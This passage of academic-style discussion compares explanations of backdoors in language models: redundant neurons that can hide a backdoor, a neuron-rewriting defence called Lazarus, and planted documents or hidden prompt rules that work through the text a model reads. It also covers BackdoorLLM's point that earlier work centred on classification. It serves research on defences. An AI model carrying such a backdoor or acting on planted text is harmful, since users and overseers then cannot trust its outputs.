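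Jin and colleagues trace backdoors from earlier networks to language models. They attribute the weakness of deep networks to their complexity, their opacity and their many redundant neurons, where an attacker can hide a backdoor. Lazarus supports this explanation because it rewrites neurons that the model barely uses. But redundant neurons don't explain why a planted document or a hidden rule in a prompt works. Those attacks rely on the model using the text it receives, and removing redundant neurons would leave that text in place.

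*BackdoorLLM* identifies a different gap in earlier research, which mostly concerned vision and classification and left open-ended text generation underexplored. Classification and open-ended generation differ in the attack's payload, so the difference can appear even at a stage carried over from image classification, such as instruction data.
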